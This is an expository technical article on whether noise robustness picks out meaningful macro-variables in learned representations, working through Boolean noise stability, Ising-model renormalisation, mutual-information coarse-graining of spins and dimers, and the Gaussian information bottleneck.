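# Noise robustness as a test for meaningful macro-variables in learned representations

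## What it means for a variable to survive noise

Most systems that scientists study have far more internal detail than anyone can track. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can predict most of what matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. A trained neural network is also too detailed to track, because each layer turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. Researchers would like to describe the network with a few coarser quantities, and they need a way to tell good candidates from arbitrary ones. One proposed test is noise robustness, in which researchers disturb the fine detail at random, or shift it slightly, and keep the coarse quantities that change little.

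A system's *micro-variables* are its fine-grained quantities, such as the spin of one atom in a magnet, the brightness of one pixel, or the activation of one artificial neuron. A *macro-variable* is a function of many micro-variables that replaces them in a coarser description. *Coarse-graining* means replacing many micro-variables with fewer macro-variables and discarding the remaining detail. A neural network's *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes there. A *feature* is a property of the input, or a function of the activations, that the network can use.

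Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that the relevant features are those that "remain predictive across many noise levels". Their leading example is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Light noise blurs textures and edges, while heavy noise leaves only the overall composition, so raising the noise level coarsens the picture. They borrow their framework from renormalisation, the physicists' method of repeatedly coarse-graining a system and tracking how its description changes, but they explicitly do not claim that networks fit that method in its strict form. Their paper is a research agenda, so the suggestion is a hypothesis. It leaves two important questions open: what the features should predict, and which kind of noise they should withstand.

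### Measuring what is left

The usual measure of how well one variable predicts another is mutual information. It is defined using entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the entropy of X minus the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known, which Vu and Tran (2026), in *Dictators are most informative*, describe as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing the other. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy that is wrong 5% of the time. Then I(X;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Corrupting one value in twenty removes more than a quarter of the information, because the observer does not know which values are wrong.

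If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, and it applies whether Z comes from adding noise to Y or from deliberate computation on Y. Later layers of a network therefore cannot restore information that noise at the input has removed. Similarly, because a macro-variable is a function of the micro-variables, it can never contain more information about anything than they contain together. Its merit must be that it is short or that it loses little information when the details change.

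Kramer and Saglam (2026) note in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* that if each bit of a random string is flipped with probability p, a yes/no variable computed from the original string shares at most (1 − 2p)² of its entropy with the noisy string. At p = 0.05, the limit is 81%.

### Three things that "robust" can mean

People use "robust" for at least three different properties, and an argument that starts with one of them can easily end with another.

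A variable has a *recoverable value* if an observer who sees only the perturbed micro-variables can infer, by any method, what the variable's value was before the noise. The natural measure is the mutual information between that original value and the perturbed micro-variables.

A function has a *stable output* if it gives the same answer on the perturbed input as on the clean one. This is the usual meaning of noise robustness in engineering, and it involves no inference. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a trained network and look for the smallest bound that the network's error stays under with 95% probability. They raise the noise in small steps and test five data sets, from cancer mortality rates to handwritten digits. Their choice of noise matters more here than their results.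 They scale it to the spread of each input variable and leave categories such as gender unchanged, on the grounds that changing them would completely alter the meaning of the record. That is sensible, but it means the noise already depends on a judgement about meaning, so it can't serve as an independent test for meaning.

An *invariant relation* is a link between variables that holds when background conditions change. Umbrella counts indicate rain in one city and strong sun in another, so their relation to the weather is not invariant, even though a camera can recover the count in both cities despite heavy pixel noise.

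A variable's value can also be recoverable from noisy data when the function that originally computed it is no longer reliable. Suppose we copy a random bit 101 times and flip each copy with probability 0.05. A majority vote almost always recovers the original bit, because noise practically never flips 51 or more copies. Another way to compute the bit is to check whether the string contains an odd number of ones. This works on the clean string, which has either 101 ones or none, but on the noisy string the result is close to a coin toss.

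### Majority and parity on 101 random bits

The copies in that example all shared a value. If the 101 bits are instead independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each is again flipped with probability 0.05, about five flip on average. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) illustrates such noise with an election in which the voting machines misrecord some of the votes. Each bit agrees with its old value 95% of the time and disagrees 5% of the time, so its correlation with the old value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Any yes/no function of the whole string can be tested the same way, by correlating its value on the noisy string with its value on the clean one. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls this correlation the function's noise stability.

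The majority is the sign of the sum of the bits. With 101 bits, the sums before and after the noise both follow a bell curve closely, and their correlation is 0.9. Two such quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, because they can be drawn as two arrows at an angle of arccos(ρ), and their signs differ when a randomly oriented line through the origin falls between the arrows. For ρ = 0.9, the angle is 0.451 radians and the probability is 0.144, so the noise changes the majority about one time in seven. The noise stability is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.144 = 0.71, which equals (2/π) arcsin(0.9). This is the limit for very many bits; a direct sum for exactly 101 gives 0.72.

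The parity is the product of all the bits, +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Each flip reverses it. Because the flips are independent, its stability is 0.9¹⁰¹, or about 0.00002, so the new parity matches the old one 50.001% of the time. An observer who sees the whole noisy string can't do better. By Vu and Tran's formula, the string contains less than a billionth of a bit of information about the old parity.

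What separates the two functions becomes clear from the *noise operator*. It takes a function f and returns a smoothed one, whose value at x is the average of f over all noisy versions of x. Any function of ±1 bits has a unique expression as a weighted sum of products of bits. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The operator acts on each product separately. A single bit shrinks on average to 0.9 of its value, and since the flips are independent, a product of k bits shrinks to 0.9ᵏ of its value. The smoothed majority of three is 0.45(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.36x₁x₂x₃. The stability is the sum of the squared original weights, each multiplied by its 0.9ᵏ, which gives 3 × ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.729 = 0.86.

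Noise therefore weakens a product of bits more the higher its degree, which is the number of bits multiplied together. Parity on 101 bits is a single product of degree 101, the worst case for a function of that many bits. The majority function on 101 bits also depends on every bit, but O'Donnell shows that about 64% of its squared weight (2/π, in the limit of many bits) is on single bits, where noise does least harm. The sum of the bits has only degree-one terms, so it keeps a correlation of exactly 0.9 however many bits it includes.

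### Where the ranking puts macro-variables

A single bit also keeps 0.9, so by this measure an average over the whole system does no better than a micro-variable picked at random, and a majority does worse.

This does not depend on using correlation as the measure. Courtade and Kumar conjectured in 2013 that, of all yes/no variables one could compute from random bits, none shares more information with the noisy string than a single original bit does. They connected the question with the information bottleneck, the search for a compression of one variable that keeps as much information as possible about another. The conjecture remained unproved until September 2026, when several groups proved it independently. Vu and Tran gave one proof, and Kramer and Saglam gave another. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) contains a third. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026) also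 proved it in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* and formalised their proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. At 5% noise the single bit keeps 0.71 bits of information, while the majority keeps roughly 0.55, by numerical integration in the limit of many bits.

Two results make this less of a problem for macro-variables. The first concerns functions that no single bit dominates. The *influence* of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output. Each bit in a majority of 101 has an influence of about 8%, while in a function that just reports one bit, that bit has an influence of 100%. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* that if a yes/no function comes out each way half the time and every influence is small, it can be more stable than the majority only by an amount that vanishes as the influences shrink. The majority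 is therefore the most stable, up to that amount, once a rule excludes the micro-variables, but that rule is an extra requirement that doesn't follow from the noise test.

In the other result, Mahdavifar and Beirami let the observer keep k bits instead of one. For every k from 8 upwards, they use error-correcting codes to construct summaries that retain more information than any k of the original bits. For k from 2 to 7, their searches found no such summary, and they conjecture that none exists. The summaries they constructed are macro-variables, though hardly anybody would recognise them as a natural description of the system.

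Some macro-variables that look natural are easily disrupted by noise. One example is iterated majority, which groups the bits in threes, replaces each triple by its majority, and repeats this until one bit is left, much like the repeated block averaging of renormalisation. Each round turns a correlation of ρ into ¾ρ + ¼ρ³, so an initial correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.86, 0.80, 0.73 and then 0.64 over four rounds, which require 81 bits. After ten rounds and 59,049 bits it is 0.17, whereas a single majority vote over the same bits would give 0.71. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) lists iterated majority among the *noise-sensitive* functions, meaning that if any fixed share of the bits is re-randomised, however small, the new output becomes independent of the old one as the number of bits grows. The bits here are independent, so unlike the 101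 copies, they have no common value for successive votes to recover.

The main example in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, by Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, comes from physics. In this model, called percolation, each edge of a large square grid is kept with probability one half, the model's critical value. The variable is whether the remaining edges connect one side of the grid to the opposite side. This variable is macroscopic, and it is a standard way to describe the model's large-scale geometry, but the paper shows that it is noise-sensitive.

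### Random, displacing and worst-case perturbations

The noise so far changes values at random. A *local displacement* keeps the values but shifts their positions slightly, as when a picture stretches by a pixel here and there. For a string of bits, the nearest equivalent is to move every bit one place along and the last bit to the front. In a *worst-case* or adversarial perturbation, someone who knows the function picks the change that alters its output most. The table compares all three kinds of perturbation on the 101 independent bits. The adversary may flip five bits, about as many as the random noise flips on average.

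| Variable | Random flips (5%): correlation with old value | Shift by one place: correlation with old value | Five flips chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | 0.9 | 0 | always reversed |
| Majority | 0.72 | 1 | reversed for about two strings in three |
| Parity | 0.00002 | 1 | always reversed |

The order changes from column to column, so a claim that a variable "survives perturbation" means little unless the perturbation is specified. A single position ranks first under random flips, but it ranks last under displacement because it holds a different, unrelated bit after the shift. Parity shows the reverse pattern, since the product of the bits does not depend on their order. Random noise overturns the majority about 14% of the time, while an adversary with the same budget can overturn it in about 68% of cases, whenever the original margin was nine votes or fewer.

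### Fragile variables that matter

Even once the perturbation is chosen, the variables that survive it best need not be the most important. For example, computers often use parity as the simplest form of *checksum*, a short value sent with a message so that the receiver can detect damage. The sender sets one extra bit to make the number of ones even, and the receiver rejects any message in which it is odd. The receiver's decision depends only on parity, so flipping two bits doesn't affect it, even if that changes the majority. Engineers chose parity for this job because it is so fragile that flipping any one bit changes it and reverses the receiver's decision.

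A defender of the noise test can reply that checksums are artificial. In a gas, or in an animal that has to act on blurred sight and faint sounds, a variable that a slight disturbance scrambles is of no use to anything downstream, so the useful variables will mostly be robust. That seems right for many physical systems but is less convincing for systems that handle symbols exactly, where a single "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The reply also depends on which systems exist, which cannot be derived from the mathematics of noise. Screening the receiver's candidate macro-variables by adding random flips would still discard the parity, which determines whether a message passes, and keep the majority, which has no effect on it.

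## The Ising magnet: a network that rediscovers block spins

The bits in the voting examples were independent, and an average over all of them survived noise no better than a single bit did. In a magnet, neighbouring atoms tend to align, so the micro-variables share something that an average can preserve. The Ising model is the standard mathematical model of this, and physicists understand it well enough to check whether a neural network has found the right macro-variable.

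The model is a square grid of spins, each +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy E is minus the sum of the products of neighbouring spins, so aligned neighbours lower it. A configuration occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature. Most spins agree at low temperatures, which makes the grid magnetised, but the spins average to zero at high temperatures. The transition between the two occurs at the critical temperature T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27. The *correlation length*, roughly the distance over which spins still tend to agree, grows without limit as T approaches T_c, and at T_c there are aligned patches of every size.

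Suppose noise flips 5% of the spins of a critical magnet at random. A single spin then has a correlation of 0.9 with its original value. The correlation rises to 0.96 for the sum of a 2 × 2 block and above 0.99 for the sum of a 16 × 16 block, because the independent flips largely cancel in the sum while the spins' shared orientation does not.

### Block spins and the renormalisation group

In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed describing a magnet by replacing each small block of spins with one *block spin*. *Learning of Statistical Field Theories* (2025) spells out the usual majority rule: the block spin takes the value that most spins in the block have, or a random one if there is a tie. Applied to a 4 × 4 grid, one step looks like this:

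```
+ +   - +
+ -   - -            +  -
              ->
- -   + +            -  ?
- +   - -
```

Taking the majority in each block reduces the sixteen spins to four. Three of the blocks have a majority of three to one. The block at the lower right is tied, so a coin toss decides it.

We then rescale lengths so that neighbouring block spins are again one unit apart. The result resembles a smaller Ising magnet at a different temperature, usually with some extra weak couplings between more distant spins. Repeating these two steps is called the *renormalisation group* (RG), and the path the couplings follow as they change with each repetition is the *RG flow*.

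Each step with 2 × 2 blocks halves the correlation length as measured in grid spacings. A magnet slightly above T_c therefore looks hotter after each step, and its spins eventually become independent. A magnet slightly below T_c flows towards complete order. At T_c the correlation length is infinite, so halving it changes nothing and the magnet remains critical. Another step leaves complete disorder, complete order and the critical state unchanged, so they are called the *fixed points* of the flow. *Data Field Theory* (2026) calls this property of the critical state self-similarity, because the energy function of the block spins has the same form as that of the original spins.

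Close to the critical fixed point, a coarse-graining step that shrinks all lengths by a factor b changes a small departure u from the fixed point to bʸu, where the exponent y depends on the direction of the departure. Directions with y above zero are *relevant*, because repeated coarse-graining amplifies departures along them. Directions with y below zero are *irrelevant*, and those with y = 0 are *marginal*.

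The two-dimensional Ising model has two relevant directions. An external magnetic field has y = 15/8, so each halving of the resolution multiplies it by 2^(15/8) ≈ 3.67, and four halvings multiply it by 181. The distance from the critical temperature T_c has y = 1 and doubles at each step. A combination of couplings with y = −2 shrinks to a quarter at each step and to 1/256 after four. The temperature exponent also determines how the correlation length ξ diverges. Each step halves ξ and doubles the distance from T_c, so ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν), with ν = 1/y = 1.

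Magnets with different grid shapes, or with extra short-range couplings, usually differ only in irrelevant directions once each is at its own critical temperature, so they flow to the same fixed point and share the same exponents. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a *universality class*. The Ising class also contains fluids at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, although their molecules have nothing resembling a spin on a grid. In the terms introduced earlier, the law for the correlation length is an invariant relation, and it holds under changes to the microscopic physics as well as under noise in the microscopic state. For example, flipping 5% of the spins at random multiplies the correlation between any two spins by 0.9² = 0.81 regardless of distance, so the correlation still decays with distance in the same way.

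### A block, a buffer and an environment

A physicist must choose the block variable before carrying out an RG step. The majority is a natural guess for a magnet, but many systems have none. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) proposed a criterion that a computer can apply without such a guess: the best summary of a block is the one that contains the most information about distant parts of the system.

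The method starts from random samples of the system, generated by simulation, and divides each sample into three regions. The block V is the small area to be summarised. A buffer about as wide as the block surrounds it and is ignored. The environment E is everything beyond the buffer. A network computes a summary h from the spins in V and is trained to maximise the mutual information I(h;E), without using the energy function.

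The network is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer probabilistic network. It computes a weighted sum of the spins in the block and sets h to one of two values with a probability that depends on the sum. Estimating the mutual information requires two more networks of the same type, one trained to approximate the joint distribution of the block and environment, and the other to approximate the distribution of the block alone. The weights used to set h show which combination of spins best predicts the distant environment.

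The buffer is needed because spins just outside the block are strongly correlated with those just inside it, for reasons that have little to do with the large-scale state. At the critical point, the correlation between two copies of a local variable at distance r falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is the variable's *scaling dimension*. For a single spin Δ = 1/8, and for the local energy Δ = 1. Going from distance 1 to distance 10 reduces the spin correlation to about 56% of its value and the energy correlation to about 1%. In two dimensions y = 2 − Δ, so a smaller Δ means a larger y, and the buffer filters out the less relevant variables in one step where ordinary RG would need many. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee et al., 2020) later proved for a broad class of systems that, with a large enough buffer, this criterion selects the most relevant variable.

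### How far the network recovers the theory

For a 2 × 2 block and a single summary variable h, the trained network gave all four spins equal weight, so the block's average magnetisation determines h, which makes h Kadanoff's block spin. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel allowed four summary variables for the four spins, each variable tracked a different spin, as expected when no compression is needed.

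The criterion does not always favour a majority vote, because the best summary depends on how the block is connected to the rest of the system. The four spins in a 2 × 2 block all lie on the edge and are equivalent by symmetry, but in 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 blocks the network put most of its weight on the spins at the edge and little on those inside. For a one-dimensional chain, Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that the criterion favours keeping one spin at the end of the block and discarding the rest. By their approximate measure, this retains twice as much information as a vote between the two end spins, while a vote among all the spins in a long block retains almost nothing. Keeping single spins is the known best scheme for the chain, so the criterion is working correctly.

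They then applied the procedure repeatedly to 128 × 128 magnets, for up to four RG steps, retraining the network each time. To track the flow, they estimated the temperature of the coarse-grained magnets from the mutual information, which rises almost linearly with 1/T near the critical point. Magnets that started above T_c became hotter and those that started below it became colder, which located the critical temperature to within 1%. They estimated ν to be 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

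That margin rules out the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds only to the average of all the others and ν is ½. But the margin is too wide to identify the universality class with much confidence. The three-state Potts model, in which each site takes one of three values, has ν = 5/6 ≈ 0.83, barely outside the range. A correct exponent is also weak evidence for the particular summary the network found because, as Koch-Janusz and Ringel point out, an exact RG step preserves critical behaviour whichever block variable one uses. The choice still matters because a good block variable keeps the couplings between block spins simple and short-ranged, which makes the next step feasible.

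Another result suggests that approximate exponents are easy to get. *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group* (2025) trained small networks to reverse the coarse-graining of the Ising model, turning coarse configurations into finer ones. Networks with as few as three parameters gave reasonable exponents, and adding layers did not help. But tests showed that the enlarged configurations did not follow the exact probabilities of a critical magnet.

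### Dimers, where the plain average is useless

The dimer model is a harder test. Its micro-variables record which edges of a square grid have a dimer on them. Each dimer joins two neighbouring points, and every point must belong to exactly one dimer. Counting dimers can't distinguish one arrangement from another, because every arrangement on a given grid has half as many dimers as points.

The useful variable comes from a less obvious construction, which assigns a height to each square of the grid. Going clockwise around a point, the height rises by 1 across each empty edge and drops by 3 across a dimer, with the direction reversed at alternate points. Each point has three empty edges and one dimer, so the changes around it sum to zero and the heights are consistent. The slope of this surface obeys the same conservation law as an electric field in empty space, and theorists have long known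 that it governs the model at large scales.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained their network on dimer samples without giving it any information about heights, and it found the slope. The weights alternate in sign, so a dimer counts as positive in one position and negative in the next. These contributions add up when the surface has a uniform slope and cancel when it is flat.

They also placed extra pairs of spins between the dimers as a distraction. The spins in each pair were strongly coupled to each other but independent of the dimers and of all other pairs. The network gave these spins zero weight. For comparison, they trained a restricted Boltzmann machine in the standard way, to reproduce the probabilities of the data. With few summaries available, it picked out the spin pairs and missed the dimers. A physicist who coarse-grained with those summaries would discard the entire dimer system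 in the first step.

If the two spins of a pair always agree, the pair stores one random bit twice. If 5% of spins are then flipped at random, an observer could recover about 0.88 bits of it, compared with 0.71 for a bit stored once. A test that ranks variables by how well their values survive random flips would therefore rank the pairs highly. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion rejects them because their values carry no information about anything outside the pair.

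Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, extended the dimer experiment to a model in which parallel neighbouring dimers attract each other. They also replaced the slow estimate of mutual information with one that uses a second network, the critic, to score how well a summary h matches an environment E. Some pairs come from the same sample and some from different samples. The better the critic separates the two kinds, the more information h must share with E, so its performance gives a lower limit on the mutual information I(h;E). This made the calculation a thousand to ten thousand times faster, with typical runs of about 30 seconds.

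The attraction gives the model two regimes. Below a temperature of about 0.65, the dimers line up in columns, in one of four possible arrangements. There the summaries held exactly 2 bits of information about the environment, enough to identify the arrangement. Above that temperature, the information decreased as a power of the buffer's width, which is the sign of a critical phase. The companion paper *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) found that the information falls exponentially in the ordinary high-temperature phase of the Ising model.

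The learned summaries changed with the temperature too. At high temperatures they were again alternating patterns, which Gökmen and colleagues show algebraically coincide with the slope. At low temperatures they included patterns that repeat around small squares of the grid. In the known theory these correspond to the sine and cosine of the height, suitably scaled, with a scaling dimension of exactly 1 in the limit of infinite temperature. To check this, Gökmen and colleagues applied the trained network to pairs of places at increasing distances and fitted the decay of the correlation between its outputs. The best fit was a power of 2.00074, which gives a dimension of 1.00037. They give no error bar, so the last digits should not count for much, but the agreement is far closer than for the Ising exponent.

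In the same experiment, the system's finite size made the dimers appear to have a further kind of order. The average of the small-square patterns remained well above zero for some way above the transition, though it would vanish in an infinite system. If the buffer is too narrow, less relevant variables contribute, and if it is too wide, the signal is lost in sampling error. A width of about a dozen sites was enough in practice.

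Later versions add noise to the method. *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (2023) uses adjustable noise to limit how much information h can convey, so that the network learns the most informative variable first and then weaker ones. *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (2026) applies the approach to three critical models and uses the trained network as a new way to measure their large-scale variables. It also explains why the method caps the variance of the network's output. The noise has a fixed size, so without a cap the network could make the noise negligible by enlarging its output, without learning anything better. Any noise test on a learned variable needs a similar rule, because otherwise a variable can look robust just because it is large.

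One can also define coarse-graining by what it discards. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) studies φ⁴ theory, a relative of the Ising model whose spins take continuous values. An invertible network splits each configuration into a part to keep and a part to discard, and it treats the discarded part as independent Gaussian noise. Variables that are independent of one another can't contain a long-range pattern. Earlier work had shown that treating the discarded part this way is equivalent to maximising the information about the environment.

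### Which parameters the coarse data can reveal

So far the perturbations have acted on the spins. One can also perturb the model's parameters and test whether the change is detectable in coarse data. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) does this for an Ising model whose 13 parameters are a magnetic field and 12 couplings between spins at various short distances.

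They used the Fisher information matrix g, which measures how easily data can distinguish a model from one with slightly different parameters. If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, the squared distance between the two models is the sum of g_μν δθ_μ δθ_ν over all pairs of parameters. The eigenvectors of g are combinations of parameters that one can assess separately. A large eigenvalue means that the data determine that combination precisely. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, determining its combination to the same precision requires 100 times as much data.

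Machta and colleagues simulated a 64 × 64 magnet at its critical point and coarsened the data by keeping only the spins on the black squares of a chessboard, then half of those, and so on. This discards spins without averaging them. With all the spins visible, the field and the distance from T_c already had the largest eigenvalues, and the other eleven were similar in size. As the data became coarser, the two large eigenvalues hardly changed and the rest shrank at the rates RG theory predicts.

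| Departure from the critical point | y | Its size after halving the resolution | Its Fisher eigenvalue after one chessboard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 15/8 | × 3.67 | almost unchanged |
| Temperature | 1 | × 2 | almost unchanged |
| Marginal combinations of couplings | 0 | × 1 | × 1/2 |
| Irrelevant combinations | −2 | × 1/4 | × 1/8 |
| More strongly irrelevant combinations | −4 | × 1/16 | × 1/32 |

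After four chessboard steps, which leave one spin in 16, measuring a combination with y = −2 would take 8⁴ = 4,096 times as much data as before coarse-graining. That is infeasible in practice, and it isn't necessary for predicting the coarse behaviour. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) describes the result geometrically, in terms of distances between models, which coarse-graining preserves along the relevant directions and compresses along the irrelevant ones.

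The hierarchy also appears in systems without a critical point. Machta and colleagues considered particles that hop along a line, with seven parameters that set the probabilities of the possible hops. An observer who sees the particles after one hop can measure all seven equally well. After several hops, the data depend mostly on the total number of particles, their drift and their rate of spreading, which are the terms of the ordinary diffusion equation, and the other details of the hops become increasingly hard to infer.

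These results show that the field and the temperature remain detectable even when the coarse-graining is crude, which makes it less likely that their importance is a product of the majority rule. But the results concern parameters, so they don't determine which function of the spins to use as a macro-variable.

### What a neural network lacks

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method uses distance only to assign spins to the block or the environment. Rearranging the spins within either region doesn't change the mutual information. On a grid, the spins' positions determine which region they belong to. The grid is also uniform, so a rule learned on one block works everywhere. For this reason, Greenspan and colleagues describe the method as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems.

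Unlike the spins in an Ising magnet, the neurons in a typical network layer have no positions on a lattice. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a block-spin step to merge 500 neurons into 250 blocks, but it first has to order the neurons so that some count as neighbours. A different order would merge different neurons and could change the resulting "large-scale" variables. Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy of Fisher eigenvalues in models from other fields, including a neural network. They note that many such models have no clear separation between microscopic and macroscopic scales, so there is no systematic way to coarse-grain them.

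Theorists had already worked out the answers for both the magnet and the dimers. The exact solution of the Ising model gives T_c and ν, and the height construction gives the patterns the dimer network should find. Without these answers, the filters that tracked the spin pairs might have looked like a discovery, because they describe a real and very regular pattern in the data. No such theory exists yet for the features of a trained language model.

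## Gaussian variables: when the information bottleneck and renormalisation agree

Koch-Janusz and Ringel summarised a block of spins by maximising the summary's information about a distant region. Their method is a special case of the *information bottleneck*, which compresses a variable X while keeping as much information as possible about a second variable Y. The bottleneck is hard to solve in general, but it has an exact solution when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that all their weighted sums follow bell curves. We can use that solution to work out when the most informative variables are also the most robust to noise, and when both coincide with the relevant variables of the renormalisation group.

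### Compressing one variable to predict another

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses a gap in the theory of lossy compression. The theory needs a distortion function, which specifies how much each kind of error matters, but nobody knows the correct one for a signal such as speech. A second variable can often take its place. For example, the transcript determines which parts of the sound matter for recognising words, and the speaker's identity does the same for recognising voices.

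Let T be a summary computed from X, possibly with some randomness (T no longer stands for temperature). The method chooses the probabilities p(t|x) of each summary given each input so as to minimise

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits about X that the summary retains, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about Y. The aim is to keep the first small while making the second large. The parameter β is the largest number of bits about X worth keeping for one bit about Y.

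When β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty. T depends on Y only through X, so by the data-processing inequality T contains at least as much information about X as about Y. As β grows, the best summary becomes more detailed, until it contains all the information X has about Y.

Tishby and his co-authors showed that the optimal summary satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the prediction of Y from t differs from the prediction of Y from x. Two inputs that lead to the same prediction of Y therefore have the same probabilities of each summary, however different they are otherwise. Recordings of one sentence by two speakers are interchangeable if Y is the transcript, but not if Y is the speaker. Nothing in the recordings themselves determines which treatment is right.

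### The Gaussian solution

The equation above defines p(t|x) only implicitly, because p(y|t) on the right depends on p(t|x). Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005) solved it explicitly for the Gaussian case in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*. In that case, X and Y depend on each other only through linear correlation, so the optimal summary consists of weighted sums of X's components plus Gaussian noise.

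One can also rotate and stretch the axes of X so that the problem splits into independent parts. Each new axis, or *mode*, is a weighted sum of X's original components. It is independent of the other modes and has correlation ρ with one matching weighted sum of Y's components. Statisticians have used these modes since the 1930s in a method called canonical correlation analysis.

Take one mode x with variance 1, and summarise it as t = ax + ξ, where ξ is independent noise of variance 1 and a sets how strongly the summary depends on the mode. Then

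I(t;x) = ½ log₂(1 + a²),

I(t;y) = ½ log₂[(1 + a²) / (1 + a²(1 − ρ²))].

When a is small, I(t;y) is almost exactly ρ² times I(t;x). The first small fraction of a bit spent on the mode therefore yields ρ² times as much information about Y, and later fractions yield less. Including the mode is worthwhile only if βρ² is greater than 1, that is, if

β > 1/ρ².

Above this threshold, the best strength is a² = (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²). This strength starts from zero, so the mode enters the summary gradually. When there are several modes, each has its own threshold, and they enter the summary one at a time as β rises. The table shows three modes.

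| Correlation ρ with Y | Threshold 1/ρ² | Noise variance divided by signal variance | Bits about Y in the mode | Bits about Y in the summary at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 0.007 | 0 |

At β = 10, the summary retains 3.42 bits about X and provides 1.25 bits about Y. Of those 3.42 bits, 2.63 are about the mode with a correlation of 0.9. The summary contains no information about the weakest mode until β reaches 100.

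The third column shows why this is an ordering by noise. Suppose Y is a copy of X with independent Gaussian noise added to each mode, and the noise has N times the mode's variance. Then ρ² = 1/(1 + N), and the threshold 1/ρ² is 1 + N. The modes whose values are easiest to recover despite the noise between X and Y therefore enter first. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) derives an exact solution when mutual information is replaced by measures of dependence based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences.

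### What equal noise assumes

The threshold depends only on the ratio of noise to signal. Making a mode and its noise both a thousand times larger changes neither ρ nor the threshold.

The usual noise test is different because the experimenter adds the same amount of noise to every micro-variable, so the bottleneck's Y is X plus equal noise in every direction. If the noise has variance 1, a mode with variance v has a threshold of 1 + 1/v. A mode with variance 100 enters at β = 1.01, and one with variance 0.01 enters at β = 101. The test therefore ranks modes only by their variance, so a mode that varies little enters late even if it is important. The resulting summary consists of the leading principal components.

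Adding equal noise therefore means assuming that the largest fluctuations are the ones that matter. Levene and Harris partly avoided this problem by scaling the noise to the spread of each input variable. Single variables then no longer rank higher just because their spread is larger, but a weighted sum of many positively correlated variables still has a large variance compared with its noise, so it ranks high. This helps in a magnet, where the shared variation is the magnetisation. It may not help in other data, where the shared variation might be the brightness of a photograph or the volume of a recording.

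### Choosing a distant region as Y

Two distant regions of a magnet at its critical point are only weakly related. The magnet is not Gaussian, but this weak relation simplifies the bottleneck almost as much as Gaussian variables would. Gordon and colleagues rely on it in their proof that a distant region picks out the most relevant variable.

They consider a long cylinder of spins with a circumference of L sites. X is the configuration v of one section of the cylinder, and Y is the configuration e of everything to the right of a buffer L_B sites long. They assume that interactions are short-ranged, that the buffer is much longer than the circumference, and that a field theory with a single most relevant *operator* describes the system at large scales. In field theory, an operator is a local variable such as the spin or the energy at a point.

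Because interactions are short-ranged, v can affect e only through the buffer, one ring of spins at a time. Physicists describe this with a transfer matrix, a table of weights for every pair of configurations that two neighbouring rings can have. Multiplying by the matrix once moves the influence along by one ring. The matrix has certain characteristic patterns, its eigenvectors, and each of them shrinks by a fixed factor per ring. On a large critical cylinder this factor is exp(−2πΔ/L), where Δ is the scaling dimension of the corresponding operator. Over the whole buffer, the pattern shrinks to

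ε = exp(−2πΔ L_B/L).

The pattern with the smallest Δ shrinks most slowly, so after a long buffer it is practically the only one left. The joint distribution of the two regions is then approximately

P(v, e) = P(v) P(e) [1 + ε r_v r_e].

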